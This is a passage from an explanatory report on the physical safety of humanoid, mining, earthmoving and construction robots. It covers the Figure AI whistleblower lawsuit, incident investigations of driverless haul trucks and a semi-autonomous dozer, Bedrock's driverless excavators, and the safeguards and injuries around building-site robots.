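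These figures cover output, but not how close people came to the robot, how often it fell, or what it did when someone pressed the emergency stop. The running time is also short for judging safety, since a full-time employee works 1,250 hours in about seven months. Even a run without injuries would reveal little about a fault that occurs once in several years of operation.

BMW is now moving to the next model, Figure 03. All About Industries, a trade publication, reports that it will do sequencing work in logistics at Spartanburg, arranging parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Keeping people and the robot apart may be harder there than at a loading station, which stays in one place and can be fenced. Parts for sequencing usually arrive on vehicles and leave on carts, and people often handle both. If BMW keeps everyone out of the robot's area, the carts need a way through the boundary.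 If people share the area, their safety depends on the robot detecting them and stopping without falling.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots could seriously injure people.

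Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* details the complaint, in which Gruendel says that when he arrived, Figure had no formal safety procedures, risk assessments or system for reporting incidents involving its robots. In July 2025 he ran impact tests. According to the complaint, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced twenty times the force at which people feel pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He told the chief engineer that the company had to move staff away from the robots immediately.

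He also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator while an employee stood next to it. The blow narrowly missed the employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. Gruendel says he then pushed for an emergency stop to protect people working near the robots, and that the company cooperated at first but later largely dropped the project. Another safety feature was allegedly removed because of how it looked.

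Figure rejects all of this. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his claims were "falsehoods" that Figure would discredit in court. Gruendel says he received a $10,000 raise and praise for his work the day after the impact tests. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, says the company gave him a different reason on 2 September, a "change in direction". Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that he is seeking a jury trial and remedies including lost wages and punitive damages.

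The force measurements, even if accurate, do not show whether the robots endangered staff, because many factory arms could also break a skull if no fence or speed limit protected people from them. Gruendel's more serious allegations are that employees worked within the robots' reach without such protection, and that nobody kept a record of near misses. Test reports, floor plans and emails from the summer of 2025 could confirm or refute much of this.

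In December 2025 the case was still at an early stage. No court had ruled on the facts, and a verdict might not settle them. DDG explains that California law protects an employee who reasonably believes he is reporting a violation, and presumes retaliation if he is dismissed within 90 days of complaining about working conditions, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robot can fracture a skull. Even if his measurements were right, he could lose if Figure proved poor performance.

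## How are driverless earthmoving machines bounded on mines and construction sites?

Driverless trucks at a mine follow mapped lanes inside a controlled area, and every crewed vehicle that enters the area carries a device that reports its position. A truck stops when one of these vehicles is in its path, when its sensors detect an obstacle, or when it loses its radio link. Builders have recently started using driverless excavators on construction sites, where the ground changes daily and many people carry no such device.

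### How a mine controls its driverless trucks

Haul trucks carry rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump. Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, introduced the first commercial driverless haulage system in 2008 and has since commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck, which can carry 290 tonnes, according to Canadian Mining Journal. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by NIOSH, cites a count of 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident reports in many countries but found detailed ones only in Australia.

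The trucks work in an *autonomous operating zone*, a mapped area where driverless machines may move and the company controls entry by people and other vehicles. *Autonomous mobile mining plant*, a guideline from the mine safety regulator in New South Wales, the NSW Resources Regulator, takes the term from the international standard ISO 17757. Surveyors measure the roads, loading points and dumps, and engineers use the survey to draw lanes in the control software. A controller in a control room gives each truck a destination. The truck works out its position mainly from satellite signals, and the software clears it to drive a stretch of the lane ahead, called its *permission line*. If the truck strays from its lane, it brakes.

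Crewed vehicles share the zone, including dozers, graders, pickup trucks and the water carts that spray the roads to keep dust down. The software draws a safety bubble around each vehicle's reported position, and a driverless truck brakes if a bubble overlaps its path. A screen in the crewed vehicle shows the driver the trucks' permission lines, which mark where they are about to go. A vehicle without a position device may enter only with an escort that has one. The trucks also have sensors that detect obstacles, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a finding that these cannot distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle.

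In simplified form, the condition for movement is:

*truck may move = autonomous mode AND radio link working AND no bubble or obstacle in its path AND no stop command*

This condition protects people only if the map and the reported positions are right. In May 2018, a driverless drill rig in Western Australia crossed a line of cones into an area where a crewed rig was working, because someone had entered its electronic boundary incorrectly. Workers saw it and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from the other rig. At another mine, drivers of light vehicles had to lock an area in the software before working there. Some forgot or did not press the button properly, and driverless trucks drove into the area.

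### ISO 17757 and Western Australia's code

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), better known as ISO 17757, sets safety requirements for driverless and partly driverless machines and for the software, networks and other infrastructure they depend on. ISO confirmed this second edition as current in 2024. It applies to excavators on building sites as well as trucks in mines. It does not cover machines under ordinary remote control, such as demolition machines that a person steers from a few metres away.

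Western Australia has its own code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), which the Department of Mines and Petroleum wrote with mining companies and manufacturers. It applies only to mines. A mine can use another method that is at least as safe, but a court may treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard. The code advises mines to keep driverless machines apart from crewed ones where possible, design systems that shut down safely when a part fails, and prevent unauthorised changes to settings.

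The code also sets out which incidents a mine must report, including a truck that starts without an all-clear, one that fails to stop on command, and any collision. A near miss with an oncoming vehicle is only "potentially" reportable, so the regulator's records probably omit some of these near misses.

Western Australia's chief inspector of mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that his agency was reviewing the state's code for autonomous mining to bring it into line with newer safety law and technology. WorkSafe WA's web page for the code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, still referred to the state's 1994 mine safety act when it was last updated in February 2025.

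### A turning loop that nobody had marked on the ground

During a night shift on 16 August 2014, driverless trucks were hauling waste rock at Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine in Western Australia. A controller directed one truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop were live in the control software. But the intersection had no signs or markings on the ground, according to WorkSafe WA's significant incident report No. 226, *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*.

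A crewed water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not know the truck was about to turn across the road. The driver realised too late to get out of the way. The collision significantly damaged the truck and caused the driver minor injuries.

The truck was where the software allowed it to be. A screen in the water cart showed the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path. The regulator also criticised how the mine planned and assigned roads in the software. The mine could have kept the new intersection locked in the software until someone at the site confirmed that the signs were up. This form of change control also leaves a record for auditors.

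According to the AMSJ trade article *Autonomous mining trucks*, a collision with a crewed water tanker sped up work on the state's code of practice. The risks listed in the code include "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground", as happened at Jimblebar.

### Why the truck could not stop in time

The truck detected the water cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. The stopping-distance formula for factory vehicles also applies to haul trucks. The regulator's report does not give the delay before braking or the deceleration, so the values below are invented. In this example, the truck takes one second to react and then brakes at a constant rate, while the water cart keeps approaching at 30 km/h.

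| | Dry road, braking at 2 m/s² | Wet road, braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Truck's movement before braking | 11 m | 11 m |
| Truck's movement while braking | 31 m | 62 m |
| **Truck's stopping distance** | **42 m** | **73 m** |
| Time until the truck stops | 6.6 s | 12.1 s |
| Water cart's movement in that time | 55 m | 101 m |
| Gap needed between them | 97 m | 174 m |

A bubble that extends 50 m ahead of the water cart is long enough if the cart is parked and the road is dry. It is too short if the road is wet or the cart is driving towards the truck. If the truck detects a parked cart only 30 m ahead on a dry road, the truck still hits the cart at about 25 km/h. A sudden change of route near a crewed vehicle is therefore dangerous even when every sensor works.

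Mines rely on the drivers of crewed vehicles to keep clear of driverless trucks. In the Western Australian regulator's incident summaries for January 2010 to May 2021, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents involving driverless equipment, 53 of them involving haul trucks. In the most common kind, with 18 cases, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line and made it brake. Seven of those cases ended in a collision.

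The screens meant to prevent this can also distract drivers or be misread. One driver was looking at a screen between the front seats and did not notice a truck, which stopped about four metres away. A water cart driver, dazzled by a light tower at night, checked the screen and misread where the truck was. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a truck that was braking for it, and carried on. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that this driver had seen the truck and trusted it to stop, which could have been fatal on a wet road.

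### Two trucks that drove off while workers were boarding

On 29 December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed at an open-pit mine in Western Australia. Two driverless trucks stopped, and the mine sent two machine operators to drive them away by hand. DMIRS's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), the state regulator's report No. 286, describes the near miss that followed.

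Both trucks still had a radio connection. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the software was holding the trucks back with a safety bubble. The staff handling the failure believed that the trucks had lost their own connections and could not start again by themselves. Somebody gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When the last disconnected vehicle was switched off in the system, the bubble disappeared while the two operators were at the trucks.

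The trucks were in *exception mode*, a temporary stop that ends when its cause goes away. They resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into one truck's cab and took control. The other jumped clear as the second truck drove past.

The staff thought a failed radio link was keeping the trucks still. The link was working, and the trucks were held only by a bubble in their path, so removing the bubble allowed them to move. The man at the Washington bottling plant started a forklift in much the same way, by pulling away the plastic that was blocking its sensor.

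The operators did not notice the lights on each truck that showed its mode. DMIRS found that they should have approached only after someone had put the trucks in *suspended* mode. It also found that earlier communication faults may have made staff less alert to the danger, that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and that the trucks did not detect a person about to board. It told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states easy to recognise in the field.

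Better training and brighter lights would help, but they still depend on someone reading the truck's mode correctly during a network failure. A switch near the truck's ladder, which the operator locks before climbing up, would be more reliable. The truck could not move until the operator removed the lock, whatever happened to other vehicles' bubbles. This would work like the personal lock in a robot cell, though the operator would need to reach the switch without walking into the truck's path.

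Haight and Burgess-Limerick emphasise that every system involved in the incident worked as designed, apart from the communications trailer that set it off. They describe a similar incident from October 2018, in which a worker restarted a stopped truck by hand and drove it up a ramp before its position system had finished starting up. A driverless truck that was overtaking therefore received no warning, and the two collided. A risk assessment that covers only possible component failures would miss both cases. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend adding a method such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines the commands and feedback between people and machines to find combinations that are dangerous even when nothing has broken.

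The return of a lost connection can be dangerous too. In February 2019, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, a reversing truck stopped when its wireless link failed. When the link returned, the truck's laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it and kept it still, but the truck then reversed into the parked one. Fortescue's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that there was clearly some kind of error involving communication between the truck and the control room, and point out that a person could have been sitting in a vehicle behind it.

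### Wet roads

On 16 March 2019, during heavy rain, an empty driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. BHP told the regulator that a fast-moving weather system had caused the loss of traction, according to Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*. The company said the empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at about 27 km/h. Nobody was working near the trucks, and nobody was hurt.

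A lane defined in software cannot physically stop a truck from sliding out of it, and the automatic response to leaving the lane may make the slide worse, because the truck brakes hard when its tyres have little grip. In July 2017, a driverless truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. It slowed to 9 km/h while still in its lane, then left its programmed path, braked as hard as it could and slid into a windrow, a bank of earth at the side of the road. The first findings were that someone had put too much water on the ramp and that the truck had operated as designed.

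The Western Australian summaries contain ten incidents in which a driverless truck lost traction on a wet road. At Jimblebar, such events made up 27% of driverless-truck incidents over four years, according to research cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick. Crewed trucks skid too, but their drivers can see the rain, slow down and warn each other by radio. Driverless trucks rely on traction controls and on someone setting a lower speed limit for the affected road. To stop within 42 m on the wet road in the example, a truck would have to slow from 40 to about 30 km/h. The water cart driver knows the road is wet, but the limit changes only if that information reaches someone who can enter a new limit in the software.

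It is not known whether driverless trucks skid more often than crewed ones on the same roads. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think an alert, experienced driver would probably recognise the danger earlier.

### The dozer that kept pushing at Wilpinjong

A machine can stay inside its electronic boundary and still hit an occupied vehicle. On 27 May 2019, at Peabody Energy's Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a Caterpillar dozer with nobody on board reversed into a 120-tonne excavator that a person was operating. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes the incident in detail.

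The dozers were semi-autonomous. A controller in a trailer drove the first push of each job by remote control, and the dozer then repeated it in the same strip of ground, called a slot. After 12 passes without intervention, the controller had to reconnect before the dozer could continue. Three dozers were working that day under a trainee controller, with an experienced one supervising.

Two electronic fences surrounded the work area. The outer one raised an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, but did not stop the vehicle. The inner one stopped any dozer that tried to leave. Neither fence could keep a dozer away from the excavator, whose job was to clear loose material behind the slots, inside the fences. A damaged sensor had disabled the excavator's position device for the outer system, and the excavator had never had the system that the dozers used, so its position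 was not available to the dozers or the controller.

To keep the machines apart, the mine relied on radio, eyesight, a windrow behind the slots and a rule that crewed machines must stay out of active slots. The windrow was missing behind slot 16. After lunch, the excavator operator and the controllers discussed the rest of the shift, but nobody mentioned where each dozer was working. The excavator operator believed all three dozers were at the southern end, and heaped material blocked his view. He moved past the end of the windrow into slot 16 while the trainee was busy with a fault on another dozer.

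The dozer hit the excavator from behind and pushed it about 1.5 metres into the base of the rock face. It then kept reversing towards its programmed position and struck the excavator several more times. The software stopped the dozer only after its tracks had been slipping for five seconds, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator had tried to call for help, but the radio channel was busy. According to an early report by the NSW Resources Regulator, he had no other way to stop the dozer. He was not injured, but the collision had broken his ladder and he needed help to get out.

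In its risk assessment, the mine had identified collision avoidance for crewed machines as a possible safeguard but decided it was not reasonably practicable. It fitted such a system within about four months of the collision. A dozer now triggers an alert when it comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre of rotation, and stops at 20 metres. It also stops if the excavator enters the dozer's slot. Everyone who enters the area carries a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres. According to *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* in Australia's Mining Monthly, Peabody had these measures in place before the regulator published its report.

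The mine no longer requires the windrows, which the investigation had found unreliable because the dozers moved so often. Keeping them as a second barrier would have been safer, because a bank of earth does not depend on a working sensor, and the excavator's position device was broken on the day of the collision. The mine now also checks the new systems before work starts, which should catch a device that is already broken but not one that fails during the shift.

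### Do driverless trucks have fewer incidents?

Pascoe's doctoral thesis at Curtin University, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), the first study of its kind, compared the causes given in a mine's incident records with what workers said about dealing with the trucks. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) analysed 998 incidents at a Western Australian mine that had opened in 2013. Between the financial years 2014 and 2018, driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, about 11% fewer than the 968 for crewed trucks. The most common hazard was the driver's lack of awareness for crewed trucks and the condition of the road, including objects lying on it, for driverless ones. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks rather than simply removing them.

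Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite much more favourable figures from another account of work by Pascoe's team. At Jimblebar, over the same financial years, the overall rate of haul truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours. These figures are hard to reconcile with averages of 968 and 866, unless the rate rose sharply in the middle years or the two analyses counted different incidents or hours. It is also unclear how much of the fall came from automation, because a mine's staff gain experience and its roads and procedures can improve in the same years.

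Comparisons between mines also favour driverless trucks. Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its sites with driverless trucks, against 2.76 at its crewed sites. BHP reported 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks. These are the companies' own figures, and most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, so some of the tenfold difference may reflect the country or the mine. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, also finds a markedly lower risk of collision, but it cites Jimblebar as an example, so it is not fully independent evidence.

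Driverless trucks eliminate the risk of injury to a driver. In January 2018, lightning struck an empty driverless truck on a ramp, and an exploding tyre damaged the cab. The people still at risk are mostly those in other vehicles and people who walk up to a stopped truck. Collisions between trucks probably become rarer, but a mine that counts only collisions could miss the danger to people who recover broken-down trucks.

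### What changes on a construction site

Mines can control driverless trucks fairly well because one company usually runs the whole zone, the haul roads stay in place long enough to be surveyed, and the company can refuse entry to any vehicle without a position device. Construction sites often lack all three advantages.

An excavator removes the surface shown on its map, so a strip that was a safe road in the morning may end at a trench by the afternoon. Mines have this problem close to the excavator, where the software keeps moving the trucks' lanes. Dozer operators at Jimblebar who were not watching their screens found that a lane had appeared where they were working. On a small building site, nearly all the ground may be this close to the digging.

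Several employers share the site. The groundworks contractor may run the excavator while a surveyor from another firm takes measurements and a hired driver waits for a load. At Wilpinjong, even a single team left one dozer's position out of its planning talk. With four companies on site, someone has to decide who tells whom that the excavator has moved, and who may restart it after it stops.

Many visitors, such as a delivery driver who comes only once, carry no position device. Mines escort these visitors, but at Jimblebar an escort vehicle once broke down and left the vehicle it was protecting with fewer safeguards. Where nobody can be sure that everyone has a device, the excavator has to detect people with its own sensors, which may miss someone kneeling in a trench or standing behind a heap of soil.

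An excavator can also hit people without driving anywhere. As an illustration, suppose its upper body turns at five revolutions per minute, so that a bucket nine metres from the centre moves at 4.7 metres per second, or 17 km/h. If the controller takes half a second to react and one more second to stop the swing at a steady rate, the bucket travels 4.7 metres before it stops. The counterweight at the back swings too, and can crush someone against a wall.

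To protect buried pipes and cables, an excavator's digital model can include a surface that the bucket must not go below. Suppose surveyors recorded a gas pipe at a depth of 1.2 metres, and the software allows digging to 0.7 metres, leaving half a metre of soil above the pipe. Another crew then scrapes 0.4 metres off the top. If the software measures depth from the new surface, a permitted dig now ends 0.1 metres above the pipe, and an error of 0.2 metres in the original record could put the bucket through it. Setting the limit as a height above a fixed reference point prevents changes in the ground surface from shifting the limit, but doesn't correct errors in the record. To check the record, workers need to expose the pipe carefully at several points before the excavator starts.

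On a large earthworks site, the simplest way to limit a driverless excavator is to fence off the digging area and stop the machine when anyone opens the gate. Trucks still need to come in for loading, and their drivers would have to stay in their cabs. For a trench in a busy street, a fence around the excavator's full swing may leave no room for traffic.

### Bedrock's excavators in Texas and Nevada

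In August 2026, Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company led by former engineers from the robotaxi firm Waymo, announced that its excavators were working without anyone in the cab. *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt Construction, an earthworks site in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a project with Zachry Construction to move 1.2 million cubic yards (about 0.9 million cubic metres) of earth. The machines do early earthwork, such as clearing, rough digging and filling, and preparing the ground for foundations.

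Bedrock fits the excavators with sensors and a computer running a machine-learning model, which the company says it trained over tens of thousands of hours in the field. A site manager sets the initial plan. Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, told Construction Dive that the sensors cover the area all the way around the excavator, without a human operator's blind spots. The machine stops automatically if a person or object gets too close or if it detects a fault. It runs autonomously only in conditions the company has approved. These conditions amount to an operational design domain, the range of terrain, weather and traffic in which a system is meant to work.

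Remote staff help when a machine gets stuck. Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's technology chief, says the excavator monitors its own progress and "it'll call home if it gets stuck". This does not protect a person whom the sensors have missed, because nothing would trigger a call.

Before the launch, Bedrock tested its machines for a year on working sites under human supervision. Its executives did not say in either interview how close a person must be for an excavator to stop, how long a stop takes at full swing, or how often the sensors miss someone. They also gave no figures for near misses, hours worked with an empty cab, or how often a supervisor had to step in during testing. They did not say whether the automatic stop is part of the learned model or a separate safety function that still works when the model is wrong. Without this information, a contractor can only rely on Bedrock's assurance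 that the machines are ready to work around people.

More is known about the stops on the Caterpillar dozers at Wilpinjong, mainly because a regulator investigated a collision. Dozers and excavators do different jobs, so the table compares only how their boundaries work.

| | Bedrock's excavators at launch | Caterpillar's dozers at Wilpinjong after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine locates others | Its own sensors | Position devices on other machines |
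| Stated stopping rule | Stops if a person or object is "too close" | Stops 20 m from the excavator's centre, after an alert at 25 m |
| Stop available to people nearby | Not described | Portable device with a range of 400 m |
| Remote staff | Respond when the machine is stuck | Supervise several dozers and must reconnect after 12 passes |

Bedrock's method can protect a visitor who has no device if the sensors detect them. Caterpillar's system does not need a clear view of the excavator, but it can track only machines that carry working equipment. A person on foot has to press a button to stop the dozers. The 20-metre limit also leaves less margin than it suggests, because an excavator of that size can reach more than 10 metres from its centre.

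A construction site would be safer with both methods, and with a portable stop for everyone inside the machine's reach. Contractors should also ask how many excavators each remote worker supports. At Wilpinjong, the controller was dealing with a fault on one dozer when another hit the excavator. Bedrock plans to run groups of excavators, dozers and trucks together. Sofman expects fewer surges in demand for help than robotaxis face, because the machines will be spread across the country. That spread makes it less likely that one local event will stop many at once, but a faulty software update could affect every site on the same day.

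## What limits the robots that building tradespeople work beside?

Robots on building sites usually work without a fence. Some have sensors that detect obstacles or the edge of a floor, but most of the limits on them are instructions to the operator, such as how far away to stand. Operators control several of these robots partly or wholly by hand, so they can also set one moving by mistake.

### What each machine does by itself

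Demolition robots, made by firms such as Brokk of Sweden, are the least autonomous. They are tracked machines with a hydraulic arm, and a person directs every movement from a portable controller.

Hilti's partly automatic Jaibot drills ceilings for pipe and cable fixings. A worker drives it into position by remote control, and it then drills the planned holes within its reach, according to Construction Equipment's *Hilti unveils BIM enabled jobsite robot*. The 1200CX from Canvas sprays joint compound onto drywall (plasterboard) and sands it once dry. *Construction Gets a Boost With 1200CX Drywall Robot From Canvas* (Peterson, 2024) describes it as a standard UR10e robot arm on a battery-powered wheeled base. The lift manufacturer JLG bought Canvas in January 2026. JLG calls its new preview model "worker-controlled", but it can also drive itself, according to Heavy Equipment Guide's *Drywall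 robot and smart construction technology lead JLG's CONEXPO-CON/AGG exhibit*.

Descriptions of TyBOT differ even more. This robot ties rebar, the steel bars inside concrete, at up to 1,100 crossings an hour. It hangs from a gantry across a bridge deck and uses cameras to find where the bars cross. Rathmann calls it "truly autonomous" in *TyBOT Rebar Tying Robot Evolves Beyond the Screed Rail*. But a construction director at the Texas transport department, quoted in AASHTO Journal's *TxDOT Using Robots to Handle Infrastructure Tasks*, describes one worker tying rebar with a joystick. Both could be right if the worker positions the gantry with the joystick and the robot then does the tying. A contractor needs to know which movements TyBOT can make when nobody is touching the controls, and can't tell that from the word "autonomous".

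Two other machines can do most of a job without help. A welding robot from the Japanese builder Kajima travels on a track around a steel column. It measures the joint, welds it and removes the slag, the crust left on a weld. Daily Engineering & Construction News' *Kajima Develops Fully Automated Welding Robot for Large Steel Columns* (2024) reports a trial at a building site in Yokohama. The FieldPrinter 2 from Dusty Robotics is a 10 kg wheeled printer that draws the positions of walls and fittings on a concrete floor. One person sets up the laser tracker that measures the printer's position and scans any obstacles missing from the building model. The printer then drives around them.

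### Why the fence disappears

In a factory the work usually comes to the robot, but a drilling robot has to cross the whole floor, and a fence would have to move with it. Hilti's 2019 manual for the Jaibot, hosted on ManualsHive, requires 2 metres of clear space in all directions while the robot is operating. For a machine one metre square, the cleared area would be about 22 square metres, including the machine itself, and nobody could pass it in a corridor three metres wide without entering that area.

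The room also changes from day to day as other trades put up walls and leave materials behind. Canvas avoids having to update a map. Its chief executive, Kevin Albert, says in Universal Robots' *Drywall finishing robots accelerate construction schedules* that the machine detects its surroundings by itself, with "no mapping required". This saves preparation, but a site supervisor may have no map on which to mark a no-go area.

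On a building site, one worker often does jobs that a factory divides among an integrator, production staff and maintenance technicians. The Jaibot's operator drives the robot, sets up the surveying instrument that guides it, watches it drill and deals with problems. Some of this work brings the operator closer than the 2 metres that everyone is supposed to keep from the robot. Training in basic operation of TyBOT takes three to five days, according to Robotics 24/7's *Advanced Construction Robotics Aims to Disrupt Construction Industry With TyBOT and IronBOT*.

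A contractor can also keep people and robots apart by having them work at different times. In 2018 the Japanese builder Shimizu planned to use its welding and lifting robots only on night shifts, when no workers would be nearby (The Star, *Construction robots weld bolt lift to beat worker shortage*, 2018). This protects people well as long as someone checks that nobody has stayed late. Kajima's robot is designed to weld day and night, so workers need some other protection from it during the day.

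### What takes the place of the fence

**Standing distance.** A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed assumed in safety calculations for factory robots, crosses the Jaibot's 2-metre standing distance in 1.25 seconds. The manual makes the operator responsible for keeping others away and forbids standing under the arm or steering the robot towards oneself. Heavy Equipment Guide's *Drill on corrugated metal deck ceilings and concrete walls* reports that newer versions detect pipes and structural elements and adjust the arm's movements to avoid them, but this function may not reliably detect a person.

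A hold-to-run control, which stops the machine when released, suits driving from place to place, but it does not protect anyone during an automatic drilling cycle unless the worker has to hold it throughout. The Jaibot's remote control also has an emergency stop button, so the manual tells operators to keep the remote with them at all times, but the button helps only if the operator notices the danger in time.

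On slopes steeper than 5 degrees, the Jaibot's operator must lower the mast and select the slowest speed. At 5 degrees, the top of a three-metre mast leans 26 cm towards the low side, which makes the robot easier to tip over. A tilt sensor that blocked fast driving with the mast up would enforce the rule even when the operator misjudged the slope.

Sensors on Dusty Robotics' FieldPrinter check about 30 cm ahead for drops of at least 15 cm. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the printer covers those 30 cm in 0.3 seconds. Each sensor covers a circle about 15 cm across and may miss a narrow opening, so Dusty still requires edge protection near open edges. According to the company's *Floor Elevation*, the printer's software classifies a slab edge only after the sensors first detect the drop. On its first approach to an edge, the printer therefore relies on the sensors and any barrier the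 contractor has put up.

The edge matters because the printer is more dangerous to people below it than to people beside it. At 1 metre per second it has about 5 joules of kinetic energy, enough for a knock on the ankle. If it fell 3.5 metres to the floor below, it would land with about 360 joules. It can also roll downhill when idle, so Dusty tells operators not to leave it unattended on a slope.

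Dusty lets the operator switch off the printer's obstacle sensors for some journeys. The printer then travels at no more than 0.6 metres per second. The sensors come back on automatically, which is safer than relying on someone to remember to do it.

Canvas chose the UR10e arm for its drywall robot partly because its built-in force control can press the sanding tool gently enough not to damage soft compound. Limiting the force of a collision is a separate function, and even a correctly set limit on the arm does not stop the robot's base from running over someone's foot. Walls & Ceilings, a trade magazine, describes the collaborative arms on drywall robots as safe around people after a standard risk assessment, but that assessment has to include the base, the spray and the sanding head.

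Drilling concrete releases silica, which can scar the lungs. US construction employers must keep workers' exposure to no more than 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. Peterson reports that the 1200CX's vacuum removes 99.9% of the dust, but how much a person nearby breathes in also depends on how much dust the sanding produces, how well the room is ventilated and what other crews are doing. Measuring the air where people stand would determine their exposure.

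The US limit on noise is an average of 90 decibels over eight hours. Jaibot operators have to wear ear defenders, which may make it harder to hear a colleague shout a warning.

**The supervisor's attention**

Kajima says an operator can manage several welding robots from a distance while doing other work. In ENR's *JLG Acquire Canvas, Maker of Drywall-finishing Robotics Platform*, JLG's technology chief, Shashank Bhatia, describes a future in which operators on the ground control "a swarm of robots" working at height. An operator who divides their attention equally among four machines leaves each one unwatched for 45 seconds of every minute. This is safe only if each machine can stop by itself when someone comes too close.

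That kind of protection is hard to build on a construction site. Smoke, sparks and changing sunlight can blind the laser sensors that guide a welding arm, according to CCE Online News' *Robotic welding ready for dynamic construction sites*. The same conditions may also affect sensors that detect people. The article concludes that a fully autonomous site robot that needs no oversight is still "a work in progress".

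### Two injuries with demolition robots

*Workers Severely Injured Using Demolition Robots*, published by the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries in 2019, describes two accidents in which an operator was too close to the machine he was controlling. The department does not name the manufacturers and warns that its data are preliminary.

In the first accident, an experienced operator was demolishing a ventilation system with a hydraulic shear. He wore the machine's wired controller at his waist. After repositioning the machine, he needed to move its power cable before lowering an outrigger, one of the legs that steady it. He had not put the machine into emergency stop mode. As he reached for the cable, he bumped the controller against the machine, which moved and pinned him between the outrigger and a wall.

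He lost consciousness. A colleague found him and tried the remote control, but the machine did not move. Other workers cut the power and tried to push the machine away with a small loader. They needed several attempts to free him. His chest was severely crushed, and he was off work for several months. He usually worked with a partner but was alone that day.

In simplified form, the condition for movement was:

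*machine may move = power on AND a control pressed AND no emergency stop active*

The condition does not include where the operator is standing. The remote control protected him by letting him work from outside the *risk zone*, the area where the machine could hit or crush someone. Once he stepped inside, the controller at his waist could start the machine next to him. A held-to-run lever may not help there, because the machine can press against the controller and hold the lever over. An enabling switch, like the one on a robot programmer's handset, would make an accidental start much less likely.

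In the second accident, an operator was breaking concrete while standing in the narrow space between the machine and an excavation wall. As he tried to press harder with the breaker, the front outrigger lifted off the ground. The machine suddenly shifted forward, and the outrigger came down on his foot. He raised it with the remote control but suffered broken bones and nerve damage.

The machine can lift itself because the arm acts as a lever. If its centre of gravity is 0.8 metres in front of its rear supports and the breaker pushes down 3 metres in front of them (both figures are invented), the front lifts once the breaker pushes with a force equal to 27% of the machine's weight. With the arm drawn in to 1.6 metres, the force needed rises to 50%. The operator can therefore create a new hazard at his feet by extending the arm, without driving the machine.

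His employer's hazard analysis for the job identified the swing of the arm as a danger but missed the outrigger. The man had 23 years' experience in construction but only five days on this machine, and his training was a demonstration and a brief look through the manual.

The risk zone changes constantly with the arm's position, the surface and the task, according to IronPros' *5 tips to maximize jobsite safety with remote controlled demolition machines*. The article advises keeping everyone beyond the arm's reach and using a spotter, a second person who watches the area. The Washington department also suggests a spotter, and says nobody should enter the zone until the machine is in emergency stop mode or has no power. It recommends considering a proximity system, such as one that detects radio tags worn by workers.

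A tag system that stopped the machine would do more than one that only sounded a warning. It could have stopped the accidental movement in the first accident. In the second, stopping the machine after the outrigger had lifted might have been too late, so the system would have had to keep the operator from starting work in that spot.

Two cases from one state are not enough to estimate how often such injuries happen. Washington's investigators find cases by searching injury records for keywords and reading reports from field inspectors, according to NIOSH. There is even less evidence on the safety of the drilling, finishing, tying, welding and layout robots. Their manufacturers mostly publish figures on output, such as Canvas's claim of schedules up to 60% shorter. A field study could count how often people come within 2 metres of a working Jaibot and how often its operator has to stop it.

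### Which standard covers an arm on a moving base?

No single standard clearly covers a factory arm that a contractor moves around a building site. In the scope of ISO 10218-1:2025, the only exclusion specific to arms on mobile platforms is for "mobility" hazards (ISO, 2025). The standard therefore plausibly covers the Canvas arm hitting someone but not the base running them over. It also excludes noise, which can matter on a building site.

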